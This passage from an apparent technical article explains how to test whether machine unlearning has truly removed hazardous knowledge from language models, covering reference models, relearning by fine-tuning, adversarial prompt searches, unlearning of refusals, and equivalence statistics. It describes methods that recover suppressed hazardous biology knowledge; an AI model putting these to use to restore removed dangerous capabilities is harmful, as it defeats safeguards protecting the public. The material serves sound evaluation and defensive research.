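In the biology study, RMU lasted 50 steps and the strict document filter lasted 350. Document filtering had a much smaller advantage over RMU in the medicine study, so a tester can't substitute a standard ratio for a measured reference. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model in that study was also much worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text. Its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, but a tester who compared only the initial scores would have judged it to have the least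 medical knowledge.

With removable parameters, one training run can produce two models to compare, one from before the removal and one from after. Shilov and colleagues estimate that this method slows the learning of general knowledge by 5% or 6%, so it takes far less compute than a second run. But the model was trained on the biology data before the removal, and the remaining parameters may hold some of what it learned.

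To measure this leakage, they trained smaller models on stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They first trained ordinary models on all the English and increasing amounts of Spanish, which let them convert any Spanish score into an equivalent number of Spanish training tokens. They then trained a model with removable parameters, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed those parameters, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled material had leaked. Testers of unlearning could use the same method to report the remaining capability as an equivalent amount of training data, such as a million tokens on the subject, which is more informative than a score. However, the method requires many training runs and is practical only for small models.

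A model can also be harder to teach than the reference. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most strongly medical documents, 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At 1 billion parameters, this model reached the unfiltered model's level after training on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, compared with 0.10 million for a model trained with filtering alone.

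The model relearns about 20 times more slowly than the reference, even though its training used those documents, in reverse. Before fine-tuning, it was already much worse than the filtered model at predicting the answers to medical questions. It therefore fails the retraining claim but easily meets the relearning claim. A developer worried about misuse should welcome the extra resistance, but someone who has promised a match with the retrained model should report the difference as a mismatch.

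### Errors in the reference

If the filter misses hazardous documents, the reference model may learn from them, and a model that matches its performance may still have the dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in their evaluation sets. At that rate, if the training data contained a million such documents, about 20,000 would get through.

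A filtered model can still learn a capability from the few documents that the filter misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases in a few of its English training documents. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models will need even fewer missed examples. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. Testers can check for leaks by testing the reference model for the capability. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored at the guessing rate when the answer options were hidden, so it probably learned little from the documents that got through.

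Filtering too much causes the opposite error. In O'Brien and colleagues' evaluation sets, only 44% to 58% of the documents flagged by the list of terms were about the hazardous subjects. The terms included "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", which also appear in a lot of harmless research. The share was lower when the set included web documents, and it could be even lower in a full training corpus, where hazardous documents are rarer.

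A reference model trained on filtered data may lack ordinary biology as well as hazardous biology. Suppose it scores 27% on a hazardous-biology test and an unlearned model scores 33%. The 6 extra points could come from hazardous knowledge that survived unlearning, or from harmless knowledge of cells and proteins that helps on some questions. The tester should also compare the two models on harmless biology. If the unlearned model leads by a similar amount there, a likely explanation is that the filter removed too much harmless material. If the two models score equally, surviving hazardous knowledge is more likely.

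Not knowing a subject also makes a model somewhat worse at neighbouring subjects. When Shilov and colleagues removed only the articles labelled as biology, the model also became worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A reference model that lacks biology should therefore be somewhat worse at medicine, but exactly how much worse depends on where one draws the boundary of biology.

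Testers can see how much the choice of filter matters by using two reference models, one trained on narrowly filtered data and one on broadly filtered data. If the unlearned model scores above both, some of the knowledge has probably survived. If it scores between them, the conclusion depends on the filter, and the tester should report that. O'Brien and colleagues have released models for such comparisons, including one whose filter removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage of training and 2.02% in the final stage.

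Reference models can also differ for reasons unrelated to the subject. The weakly filtered model scored 7 points higher than the strongly filtered one on predicting the last words of passages, which has nothing to do with pathogens. Random variation in training adds to such differences. Khan and colleagues therefore say that their reference is "not a gold-standard oracle". It depends on one training recipe, and other models trained on the same retained data could be equally valid.

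### Training order and the limits of unlearning

Developers usually train large language models in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then safety. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that the order of the stages can determine what unlearning does. They studied *local* methods, which calculate their updates only from the forget set. One example is gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the weights to make the model worse at the forget-set examples.

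Their theorem concerns linear regression with more adjustable weights than the data can determine. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Both then go through the same gradient ascent on the same forget set. They prove that, after enough steps, the difference between the models' predictions on new examples grows at least exponentially. Once the models are more than twice the allowed distance apart, at most one of them can be within the allowed distance of any single reference model.

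The difference grows because each step moves a model in proportion to its current error, so a model that starts with a slightly larger error moves faster. If $\Delta_0$ is the initial difference between the two models' weights, the difference after $t$ steps is

$$\Delta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta_0$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $M$ depends on the forget set and the step size. In a direction where $M$ adds 10% per step, a difference of 0.1 grows to about 11.7 after 50 steps.

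Real language models are nonlinear, and developers stop gradient ascent early because too much of it ruins a model. Yu and colleagues therefore tested models of about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each model in four stages: instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. Only the position of the refusal stage varied. They then used three local methods to unlearn the refusals. The table shows how much gradient ascent reduced the average log-probability of refusing in Llama-3.1-8B.

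| Position of the refusal stage | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-probability after unlearning | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |

The same procedure had about five times as much effect when the refusals came first as when they came last. Unlearning was slowest with the refusals last in 13 of the 15 combinations of the five models and three methods. The copies did not all start at the same level, so these falls do not show exactly how far apart the copies ended. But Yu and colleagues also found copies of two Llama models that began with nearly identical predictions and still diverged during unlearning.

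The other three stages always came in the same order, so retraining without the refusals would use the same procedure for all four copies. Yu and colleagues did not train this reference model or try to find out which copy came closest to it. Their argument requires only that the copies differ widely, because then they cannot all match one reference.

In a smaller experiment, researchers taught Llama-3.2-3B two differently worded answers to the same requests, along with a refusal, in six orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one wording. In two of the orders, the other wording also became less likely than the refusal, but in the other four, only the targeted wording did. A developer who finds that a method removes a whole idea from one model could therefore be wrong to expect the same result in another model trained on the same data in a different order.

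Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a related limit for methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. The difficulty here is that different datasets can produce the same model, whereas in Yu and colleagues' case the same data produces different models. For example, suppose a program reads points on a line, each labelled "yes" or "no", and stores only the leftmost "yes". One dataset has "yes" at 3, 5 and 8, and another has it at 3, 7 and 8. The program stores 3 for both. Retraining without the point at 3 gives 5 for the first dataset and 7 for the second. An unlearning method that has only the stored 3 and a request to forget that point cannot determine which result is right.

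The missing information must come from elsewhere, such as the retained data, training records or a model designed to store more than it needs. Yu and colleagues likewise exclude methods that use retained data, that prepare for unlearning during training, or that offer certified guarantees through stronger access to the data or model. RMU also trains on retained text, so their theorem doesn't cover it and leaves open whether training order affects it.

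Yu and colleagues conclude that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed target for local methods when models train in stages. That is a good reason not to promise that a local method will always match the retrained model, but the retrained model is still useful for measurement. In the example with points on a line, anyone who has the data can retrain, get 5 or 7, and measure how far the unlearned result is from it. Similarly, a tester who knows a language model's training history can retrain with the same stages in the same order, leaving out the forget set. The result will apply to that model, and a model with a different history will need its own test.

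### Testing without a reference model

Most testers have a finished model and cannot train an otherwise identical one that never had the capability. They can still test the unlearning method using invented facts, which the model cannot already know. They make two copies of the model, train one on the invented facts, unlearn them, and compare it with the other copy. They should also train the second copy on different invented facts in the same style, because training on the style alone can raise scores.

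Yu and colleagues found that recently taught material was usually the hardest to unlearn, so facts taught just before the test may behave differently from knowledge acquired early in training. A tester can add other training between teaching the facts and unlearning them, and try several orders. The models from Wei and colleagues are closer to the real case because their insertions were part of the original training.

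Testers can use real material that postdates the training data instead of invented facts. A model whose training text ends in June cannot have read a report on an experiment first described in September, so before it is taught the report, it can serve as its own reference for the details. The tester should still question it at that stage, since it may be able to guess some answers from older research. Wei and colleagues used Wikipedia passages about events after their web data ended, partly to reduce the chance that the supposedly clean model had already seen them.

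These substitutes test facts that someone added on purpose. To test the removal of a broad subject, a developer can train two smaller versions of the large model, one with the subject and one without, and apply the unlearning method to the first. It is best to do this at several sizes, because testing only a small model can greatly underestimate a method's effect on a larger one. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, training against medicine made relearning 3 times slower than filtering alone at 113 million parameters, but 20 times slower at 1 billion. For RMU, applied after filtering, the ratio stayed between 1.3 and 1.5.

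The amount of hazardous text should shrink along with the rest of the data. Wei and colleagues found that a model memorises a text better when it appears once in a small corpus than once in a large one. A small twin trained on all the large model's hazardous documents, but far less of everything else, may therefore memorise those documents unusually well and make the unlearning method look worse than it is.

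Some tests don't need a retrained model for comparison. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes looking for statistical dependence that training on the forget set leaves in the model. Like other privacy tests, this method checks whether particular data still influences the model, which doesn't establish whether the model has knowledge of the subject.

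## Testing by fine-tuning: recovery or new learning

Unlearning can leave knowledge in a model's weights but keep it out of the model's answers, so questioning alone may never reveal it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can make the knowledge accessible again. Feng and colleagues cite work by Zora Che and others suggesting that fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much knowledge as adversarial prompts. A relearning test is therefore one of the hardest tests for an unlearning method to pass.

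Fine-tuning can recover knowledge a model already had or teach it something new, and a rise in score from 27% to 50% doesn't by itself show which happened. To find out, testers can give the same training to a model that never had the capability and compare the results. They can also train the original model on some facts and test it on others, but this often fails without the comparison model.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

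Deeb and Roger introduced the first precaution. They retrained unlearned models on four fifths of the removed facts and tested them on the rest, the *held-out* facts. An unlearning method often suppresses all its target facts in a similar way, so reversing the suppression for some tends to reverse it for the rest.

The design requires independent facts, because otherwise training on one fact can teach another. WMDP contains some near-duplicates, including two questions about the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger removed similar questions and those that tested a skill, leaving 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They also used plain statements for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so the test did not simply reverse the unlearning in the same format.

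The model recovered to at least 88% of its original accuracy with each of the three unlearning methods, including RMU, when unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. The facts were dates of historical events, general examination questions and the reduced WMDP set, all of which the model had learned in its original training.

Unlearning seemed more robust for the birthdays of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. They therefore warn that tests on freshly taught facts may make a method look better than it is. Yu and colleagues had found recently taught material the hardest to unlearn, but they measured how much unlearning changed the model, not whether the material came back.

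The birthdays were still useful for checking the test itself. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of them. It scored 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the difference is probably luck, because this was the highest score from several training settings. The retraining taught the model almost nothing about the held-out birthdays, as the test requires.

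Deeb and Roger also ran a *positive control*, which checked whether the test could detect knowledge that was definitely present. They taught a model the birthdays while allowing only the first half of the network to change, then had it unlearn them while allowing only the second half to change. The unlearning could not have erased anything from the first half, yet accuracy fell to 32%, which looks like near-total ignorance. Retraining brought accuracy back to 92%, so the test did detect the knowledge. They are unsure how well this result carries over to knowledge that a model hides in a less artificial way.

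A high score on held-out facts is strong evidence against the claim that the weights contain no information about the answers, provided a model that was never taught the facts scores low after the same training. A low score is weaker evidence for the claim, because retraining on some facts might not uncover the others if the unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the network.

### How a test can teach what it looks for

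Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 questions from a multiple-choice version of the TOFU benchmark, which had ten questions for each of 200 invented authors. They expected no improvement on held-out questions, because facts about one invented person should not help predict facts about another. The model improved on them anyway, even though it could not have known about these authors, probably because most test questions, unlike random birthdays, have patterns. A tester who repeats this should keep all ten questions about an author on the same side of the split, so that an answer about an author's birthplace cannot help with a question about the same author's nationality.

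Even if testers hold out some facts from fine-tuning, the model may still learn something new from the test, so they have to measure how much it learns for each set of questions.

Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about prompts. Jakub Łucki and colleagues had searched for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each WMDP biology question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55%. There are about 1,300 questions with four options each, and choosing among four options takes 2 bits, so Feng and colleagues estimate the information in the correct answers as

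$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1430 \text{ bits}$$

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so a string of 100 tokens can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

In principle, the prompt has enough room to supply the answers itself. The first figure is even a little generous to the defenders of the test, because a guesser gets a quarter of the answers right without any information. Raising expected accuracy from 25% to 55% takes at least

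$$2 - H(0.45) - 0.45\log_2 3 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

per question, where $H(0.45)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with a probability of 45%. That comes to only about 380 bits for the whole test.

The prompt had room for the answers but may not have contained them, because the search used fewer than ten questions and had no direct access to the other answers. Feng and colleagues therefore tried to put information into a prompt deliberately. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that model and seven of the questions to search for a prompt. Adding this prompt before the questions raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had never undergone unlearning and so had no suppressed knowledge to recover. The experiment does not show whether the prompt contained biological knowledge or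 only cues for picking the right option, but a tester who saw such a rise in a model that had undergone unlearning could easily mistake it for recovery.

Fine-tuning can add far more information than a 100-token prompt. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may put into the model. Nobody yet has a good way to measure that amount, so running the same test on a model that never had the knowledge is more useful in practice.

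For example, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested whether image classifiers that had unlearned one class of object could recognise it again. They generated random artificial activations, labelled the ones the classifier was least sure about as the missing class, and retrained only the final layer on them, using no real images. They ran the same procedure on classifiers trained from scratch without that class.

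The table shows the average share of images from the removed class that each classifier recognised before and after the procedure. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections of small images, with 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 32.7% | 0% | 46.7% |
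| Unlearned with Finetune | 0% | 32.0% | 0.1% | 33.5% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0% | 33.2% | 1.0% | 75.0% |
| Unlearned with DELETE | 0% | 95.2% | 0% | 61.4% |
| Unlearned with Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 0% | 97.1% |

A classifier that had never seen the class went from recognising none of its images to recognising a third of them on one image collection and nearly half on another. On TinyImageNet, the average was 39.4%. This is probably because a classifier is unsure about images of an unfamiliar object, so a rule that assigns doubtful cases to the missing class will correctly label many of them. The rule will also mislabel some images of other classes, and the retrained classifiers' accuracy on those classes fell by 3 to 8 points.

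Without the first row, a tester would conclude that Finetune had left a third of the CIFAR-10 class intact, but comparison with that row shows no sign on average that Finetune left anything. Bad Teacher's excess over the retrained classifier is above 50 points in both collections, which is good evidence that the class survived unlearning. Dehghani and colleagues accordingly treat only the excess over a matched retrained classifier as strong evidence. However, their headline scores are the largest excess among the classes tested, and the largest of ten differences can be well above zero even when the average is not, as happened with Finetune on CIFAR-10. The averages are therefore a safer guide to how a method usually performs.

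### Training on an unrelated subject

Fine-tuning material that contains nothing about the hazardous subject can hardly teach it. One researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems and measured their accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The version unlearned with RMU rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model, while its score on the general MMLU examination fell slightly. Mathematics problems do not contain the answers to questions about viruses, so most of that biology must have been in the weights already.

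Smaller gains are harder to interpret. After fine-tuning, a version trained to say it did not know the answers rose from 35.2% to 40.4%. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about as high without the knowledge, so fine-tuning may have made this model better at using clues in the answer options. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a final score of 40% is not good evidence of hidden biology knowledge.

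After training on mathematics, a version unlearned by raising its loss on the forget set improved from 26.4% to 54.1% on the biology test, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. The unlearning had wrecked its ability to answer exam questions on any subject, and the mathematics training repaired much of that damage. Its final biology score was well above 40%, so some hazardous knowledge had probably survived. However, the size of the rise is weak evidence of how much the unlearning had specifically hidden, because much of the rise came from general recovery.

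Reading what the model writes also helps. The same researcher had raised the scores of two of these versions by ablating a direction in their activations, and then read the text they wrote for questions where their answer had changed. The text supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for one version and 47% for the other. In the rest, it either contradicted the model's choice or did not support it. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern.

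These percentages also need a baseline. On questions that the two versions had answered correctly all along, the text supported the answer in only 63% and 60% of cases, so much of the bad reasoning was a general fault of the damaged models. The samples were small and only one person judged them, but they suggest that a multiple-choice score overstates what these models could usefully explain.

### How fast the model relearns

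The held-out design works for separate facts but not for a skill such as programming, because practice on some programming problems helps with others. For skills, testers can compare how fast the unlearned model and a reference model learn from the same training.

Lee and colleagues repeated their Korean experiment with arithmetic, using a model trained on all four operations and a reference trained only on addition and subtraction. As in the Korean experiment, after the first model learned to imitate the reference, it still picked up multiplication and division much faster than the reference or a new network trained to imitate the reference. The order was the same at each of the several training speeds they tried, so the result is unlikely to depend on one particular setting.

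The usual measure of such a difference is *savings*, an idea that psychologists have used since Hermann Ebbinghaus studied his own memory in the 1880s. If $T_{\text{ref}}$ is the training that a first-time learner needs to reach a given score, and $T_U$ is the training that the unlearned model needs, then

$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_{\text{ref}} - T_U}{T_{\text{ref}}} = 1 - \frac{T_U}{T_{\text{ref}}}$$

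The ratio $T_U/T_{\text{ref}}$ is the basis of an older measure, the Anamnesis Index. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a value well below 1 suggests that some information remains. A model counts as recovered when its accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the original accuracy.

The result depends on what the first-time learner already knows. A model that had never encountered biology would learn virology slowly because it would lack the vocabulary. Compared with that model, an unlearned model that knew the vocabulary would show savings even if it had lost all its virology. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, designed an experiment to separate memory of a fact from familiarity with its parts.

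Zhou invented 576 facts, such as that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium, and gave copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, different histories with each fact:

- In the *learned* history, the model saw the fact itself.
- In the *control* history, it saw the same name and the same answer equally often, but never together.
- In the *wrong* history, it learned a different element for Myrorak.

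Every copy then trained on about 3,000 other new facts, which made it partly forget the first ones. Zhou chose the point where forgetting was deepest without damaging the model, and retrained the copies on the original facts. The measure was how much the log-odds of the correct answer rose from each copy's own starting point:

$$S = \big[L_{\text{learned}}(u) - L_{\text{learned}}(0)\big] - \big[L_{\text{control}}(u) - L_{\text{control}}(0)\big]$$

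Here $L(u)$ is the log-odds after $u$ steps of retraining. Zhou averaged $S$ over several points in the first 16 steps and over 192 facts reserved for the final test. Subtracting the starting values prevents the learned copy's remaining lead from counting as relearning.

The average difference was 0.177, so the odds of the right answer grew about 19% more in the learned copies than in the control copies. The difference was clearly above zero in all three training runs. Copies with the wrong answer had no advantage over the controls, so practice with the question did not seem to explain the result. However, the wrong answer may have interfered and hidden a small benefit from practice.

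To express this as savings, Zhou compared it with 192 facts the model had never seen, which took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 steps to learn. The learned copies needed about 0.69 fewer steps than the controls, or roughly 18% of the steps needed to learn an unseen fact. This estimate is much less certain than the difference in log-odds because Zhou measured progress after 2 and 4 steps and had to estimate the times in between, the unseen facts were not matched with the others, and in one of the three runs the uncertainty range included zero savings.

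The forgetting was also incomplete. When retraining began, the learned copies still favoured the right answers more than the controls did, though their advantage in relearning remained after Zhou adjusted for this. Stronger interference brought the two almost level, but only by damaging the model so badly that neither copy could do anything useful. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small model can retain more of a fact than its answers show, but a tester should not use 18% as a standard figure for hazardous knowledge. The experiment is most useful as a guide to choosing the control's training history. A reference model should know the names, the vocabulary and the question format, and lack only the knowledge under test.

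### Correcting for what the test teaches

A tester who has an original model, an unlearned model and a reference model can put their results into one estimate. Let $O$, $U$ and $N$ be the scores of the original, unlearned and never-taught (reference) models after identical fine-tuning. The original model's advantage over the reference, $O - N$, is what it gains from having had the capability. Suppose that the unlearned model kept a share $s$ of that advantage. Then

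$$U = N + s\,(O - N)$$

and therefore

$$s = \frac{U - N}{O - N}$$

Suppose the unlearned model scores 50%, the reference 40% and the original 66%. The table shows how the estimate changes with the score taken to mean no knowledge.

| Score that counts as no knowledge | Calculation | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 ÷ 66 | 76% |
| 25%, the guessing rate | (50 − 25) ÷ (66 − 25) | 61% |
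| 40%, the reference after the same fine-tuning | (50 − 40) ÷ (66 − 40) | 38% |

A tester could conclude from the same three models that the capability is "mostly still there" or "mostly gone", depending on the baseline. The third figure is the right measure of how much the unlearned model kept, because only that calculation removes what the fine-tuning itself taught. The reference score has to be measured after the fine-tuning. If the reference had scored 30% beforehand and the tester used that figure, the estimate would be 20 ÷ 36, or 56%.

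Deeb and Roger's figure of 88% is a ratio of the first kind. If the original model scored 60% after retraining, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score 52.8%. Using the 31.2% from their never-taught model as the reference gives

$$\frac{52.8 - 31.2}{60 - 31.2} = 75\%$$

The 31.2% comes from birthdays, so it may be too low for other subjects. Even so, the correction doesn't change their main conclusion for subjects where a never-taught model scores close to the guessing rate. The correction matters much more for question sets like TOFU's, where the training teaches a lot.

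Other researchers make similar corrections. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of TOFU's forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the same fine-tuning to a reference model trained without any of those authors. They then subtracted the share of answers that appeared to revive in the reference model from the share in the unlearned models, and called the difference "excess revival". *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a collection of methods and tests for language models, compares a model's scores after relearning with those of a retrained model, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) calls for the same comparison in models that also process images.

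A simpler alternative is to report how much the unlearned model's score rose, but this can mislead when models start from different scores. If one model rises from 25% to 50% and another from 40% to 50%, the first gains much more, but both end up knowing about the same amount. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes this point about its own results, so it also compares models that had nearly the same score before retraining and relies on the held-out score after retraining.

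The formula assumes that a model with half the original's extra knowledge will show half its extra score. This is only roughly true, and less so if the original model scores close to 100%. The estimate is also more uncertain than it looks, because it divides one difference by another. With 314 held-out questions, as in two rounds of Deeb and Roger's test, the standard error of the 38% would be about 13 percentage points if the errors in the three scores were independent. Asking all three models the same questions usually reduces the standard error somewhat. Testers should publish the three scores with the estimate, so readers can see when a large percentage is based on a small difference.

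A tester without a reference model can use the guessing rate as $N$, but should present the result as an upper estimate. This is because a reference model would normally score at least as high as guessing, and a higher $N$ lowers the estimate whenever the unlearned model scores below the original. In the example, the tester could say that the unlearned model kept at most about 61% of the capability, ignoring uncertainty in the scores.

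The amount of fine-tuning matters too. The figures below are invented, except that the middle row repeats the example.

| Fine-tuning | Original | Unlearned | Reference | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 62% | 27% | 26% | 3% |
| Moderate | 66% | 50% | 40% | 38% |
| A great deal | 70% | 67% | 66% | 25% |

After very little fine-tuning, the unlearned model has not yet recovered its hidden knowledge, so the tester wrongly concludes that the knowledge is gone. After a lot of fine-tuning, the reference has learned nearly everything the original knows, so the last estimate depends on a 1-point gap between the unlearned model and the reference, which could easily be chance. The middle row is the most informative because the unlearned model has had time to recover while the reference is still well below the original. The tester cannot know in advance how much training this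 takes, so they should measure the scores of all three models at several points during fine-tuning.

### When hidden knowledge does not come back

A fine-tuning test can also miss knowledge the model still has if it uses the wrong format. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two models, one that had unlearned hazardous biology from multiple-choice questions and one that had unlearned it from papers, on harmless material in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used in unlearning. A tester who tried only the other format, with few examples, might have reported that the knowledge was gone. Outside testers often do not know which format the developer used, so they should try more than one. They should also score the answers in more than one way, since recovery measured by the most likely answer letter can disappear when the tester scores the answer text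 instead.

Some methods are designed to slow fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that later training has less to build on. They had to try more training settings than usual, but eventually matched the accuracy produced by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who had stopped at the usual settings could have mistaken resistance to training for missing knowledge.

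Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, make slow relearning an explicit goal. They add up how far the model's error stays above its eventual minimum during relearning:

$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \big(E_t - E_{\min}\big)$$

Here $E_t$ is the error after $t$ steps. For plain gradient descent under simplifying assumptions, they prove an upper limit on this delay that depends on the model's starting error and the shape of the error surface. Neither measures stored knowledge. For instance, making a model confidently wrong raises its starting error and can lengthen the delay without removing any knowledge.

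Tran and Woo's own experiments show how much the delay depends on the training method. In image classification with plain gradient descent, their unlearned models generally had long delays. In image generation, they had to use Adam, a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights). Adding their two techniques to existing methods for removing unsafe images then reduced the delay by about 4%, which they acknowledge makes those models more susceptible to relearning. Slow relearning under one optimiser is useful protection against someone who uses that optimiser, but it doesn't show that the capability is gone.

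Song and colleagues describe a related failure with an internal measure of how close forgotten names are to reaching a model's output. Across many unlearned models, those with higher values before fine-tuning tended to recover more afterwards, though the measure could not predict which facts would return. When the researchers trained models directly to lower the measure, it fell, but the models recovered more of the knowledge under fine-tuning. A developer who trains a model against a test can no longer use that test as independent evidence.

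A broken model can also look resistant. Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after attempts to make them unlearn WMDP's subjects. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. Ranking the methods by how little the models regained would therefore have placed the methods that ruined the model near the top. Measuring general ability before and after fine-tuning exposes this problem.

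A failed recovery is therefore convincing only if the tester has shown that the same procedure can work. Deeb and Roger's model with birthdays in one half of the network and suppression in the other is a good example to follow. The tester hides harmless facts in a copy of the model, preferably in several ways, and runs the relearning test on it. If the facts do not come back, the test is too weak to show that the hazardous ones are gone. This takes much more computation than asking the model questions, and *OpenUnlearning* suggests keeping relearning tests for the final audit before release.

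## Deciding how close to the reference is close enough

An unlearned model will almost never score exactly what its reference scores, so the tester has to decide how small the difference must be for the capability to count as gone. Many testers only check whether the difference is statistically significant and, if it isn't, report that the models match.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show absence

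In a significance test, the tester assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Data from a small test rarely do, so a tester could appear to show that almost any capability was gone by asking very few questions.

In the earlier example of three models after identical fine-tuning, the unlearned model scored 50%, the reference 40% and the original 66%. Suppose the test has 157 questions, a fifth of Deeb and Roger's reduced WMDP set. The standard error of the difference is

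$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{157} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{157}} \approx 0.056$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 10-point difference, from about −1 to 21 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant. But it also includes 20 points, which would mean the unlearned model had kept about three quarters of the original's advantage over the reference. A test of this size would miss a true 10-point difference more than half the time.

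The same problem arises in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made image classifiers unlearn one class at a time, then tried to recognise pictures of that class by comparing each picture's activations with the average activations of five examples. On CIFAR-100, this worked for 25.5% of pictures in both the unlearned and the retrained classifiers. The researchers rightly did not conclude that unlearning was as good as retraining. They had tested only ten classes, the results varied widely between classes, and even an untrained network reached 22.4%. On CIFAR-10, where the method was more discriminating, it recognised 93.2% of pictures in the unlearned classifiers and 41.5% in the retrained ones.

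### Requiring the whole interval to fit inside a margin

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. Before testing, the tester chooses a *margin* $\Delta$, the largest difference they will accept as absence. It serves the same purpose as the tolerance $\tau$ in Yoon and colleagues' definition of approximate unlearning. If the interval for the difference runs from $d_{\text{low}}$ to $d_{\text{high}}$, the tester concludes that the models are equivalent only if

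$$-\Delta < d_{\text{low}} \quad\text{and}\quad d_{\text{high}} < \Delta$$

Researchers usually use a 90% interval, which gives the same result as two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. A 95% interval is stricter, which suits a claim that might justify publishing a model's weights. A developer worried about misuse needs only the upper limit, because a model that knows less than the reference is no more dangerous, but the retraining claim requires both limits.

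The table shows four possible results with a margin of 5 points.

| Questions | Unlearned model | Reference | 95% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 50% | 40% | −1.0 to 21.0 | Undecided |
| 1,273 | 50% | 40% | 6.2 to 13.8 | Present beyond the margin |
| 157 | 40% | 40% | −10.8 to 10.8 | Undecided |
| 1,273 | 41% | 40% | −2.8 to 4.8 | Absent within the margin |

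In the third row, the scores are identical, but the test is still inconclusive. With 157 questions, no plausible result could have shown absence, and the tester could have worked this out beforehand. If both models have a true score of 40%, the test needs about 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of showing absence to within 5 points. WMDP has only 1,273 biology questions.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two audio systems on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference in ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so one system was probably slightly better, but not by enough to matter under that margin.

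Failing to show equivalence does not prove a difference. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) compared unlearned models with their baseline models on retained material, using a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the comparisons showed equivalence. On one English measure the average fell from 0.98 to 0.79, but on a Dutch measure it fell only from 1.0 to 0.979. According to the paper, small samples made some of these tests uninformative. Showing a difference beyond the margin requires the whole interval to lie outside it.

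### Pairing questions and repeating runs

If both models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only the unlearned model answers correctly, and $c$ the share that only the reference does. The difference in scores is $b - c$, and with $n$ questions its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose $b$ is 16% and $c$ is 6%. The difference is still 10 points, but the interval narrows to between 2.8 and 17.2 points with 157 questions, and to between 7.5 and 12.5 with 1,273. The smaller test now shows that the unlearned model does better than the reference, but not whether the gap exceeds 5 points. If the models are equally good and disagree about as often as in this example, pairing also lets the tester show that the capability is absent with about 925 questions instead of 2,000.

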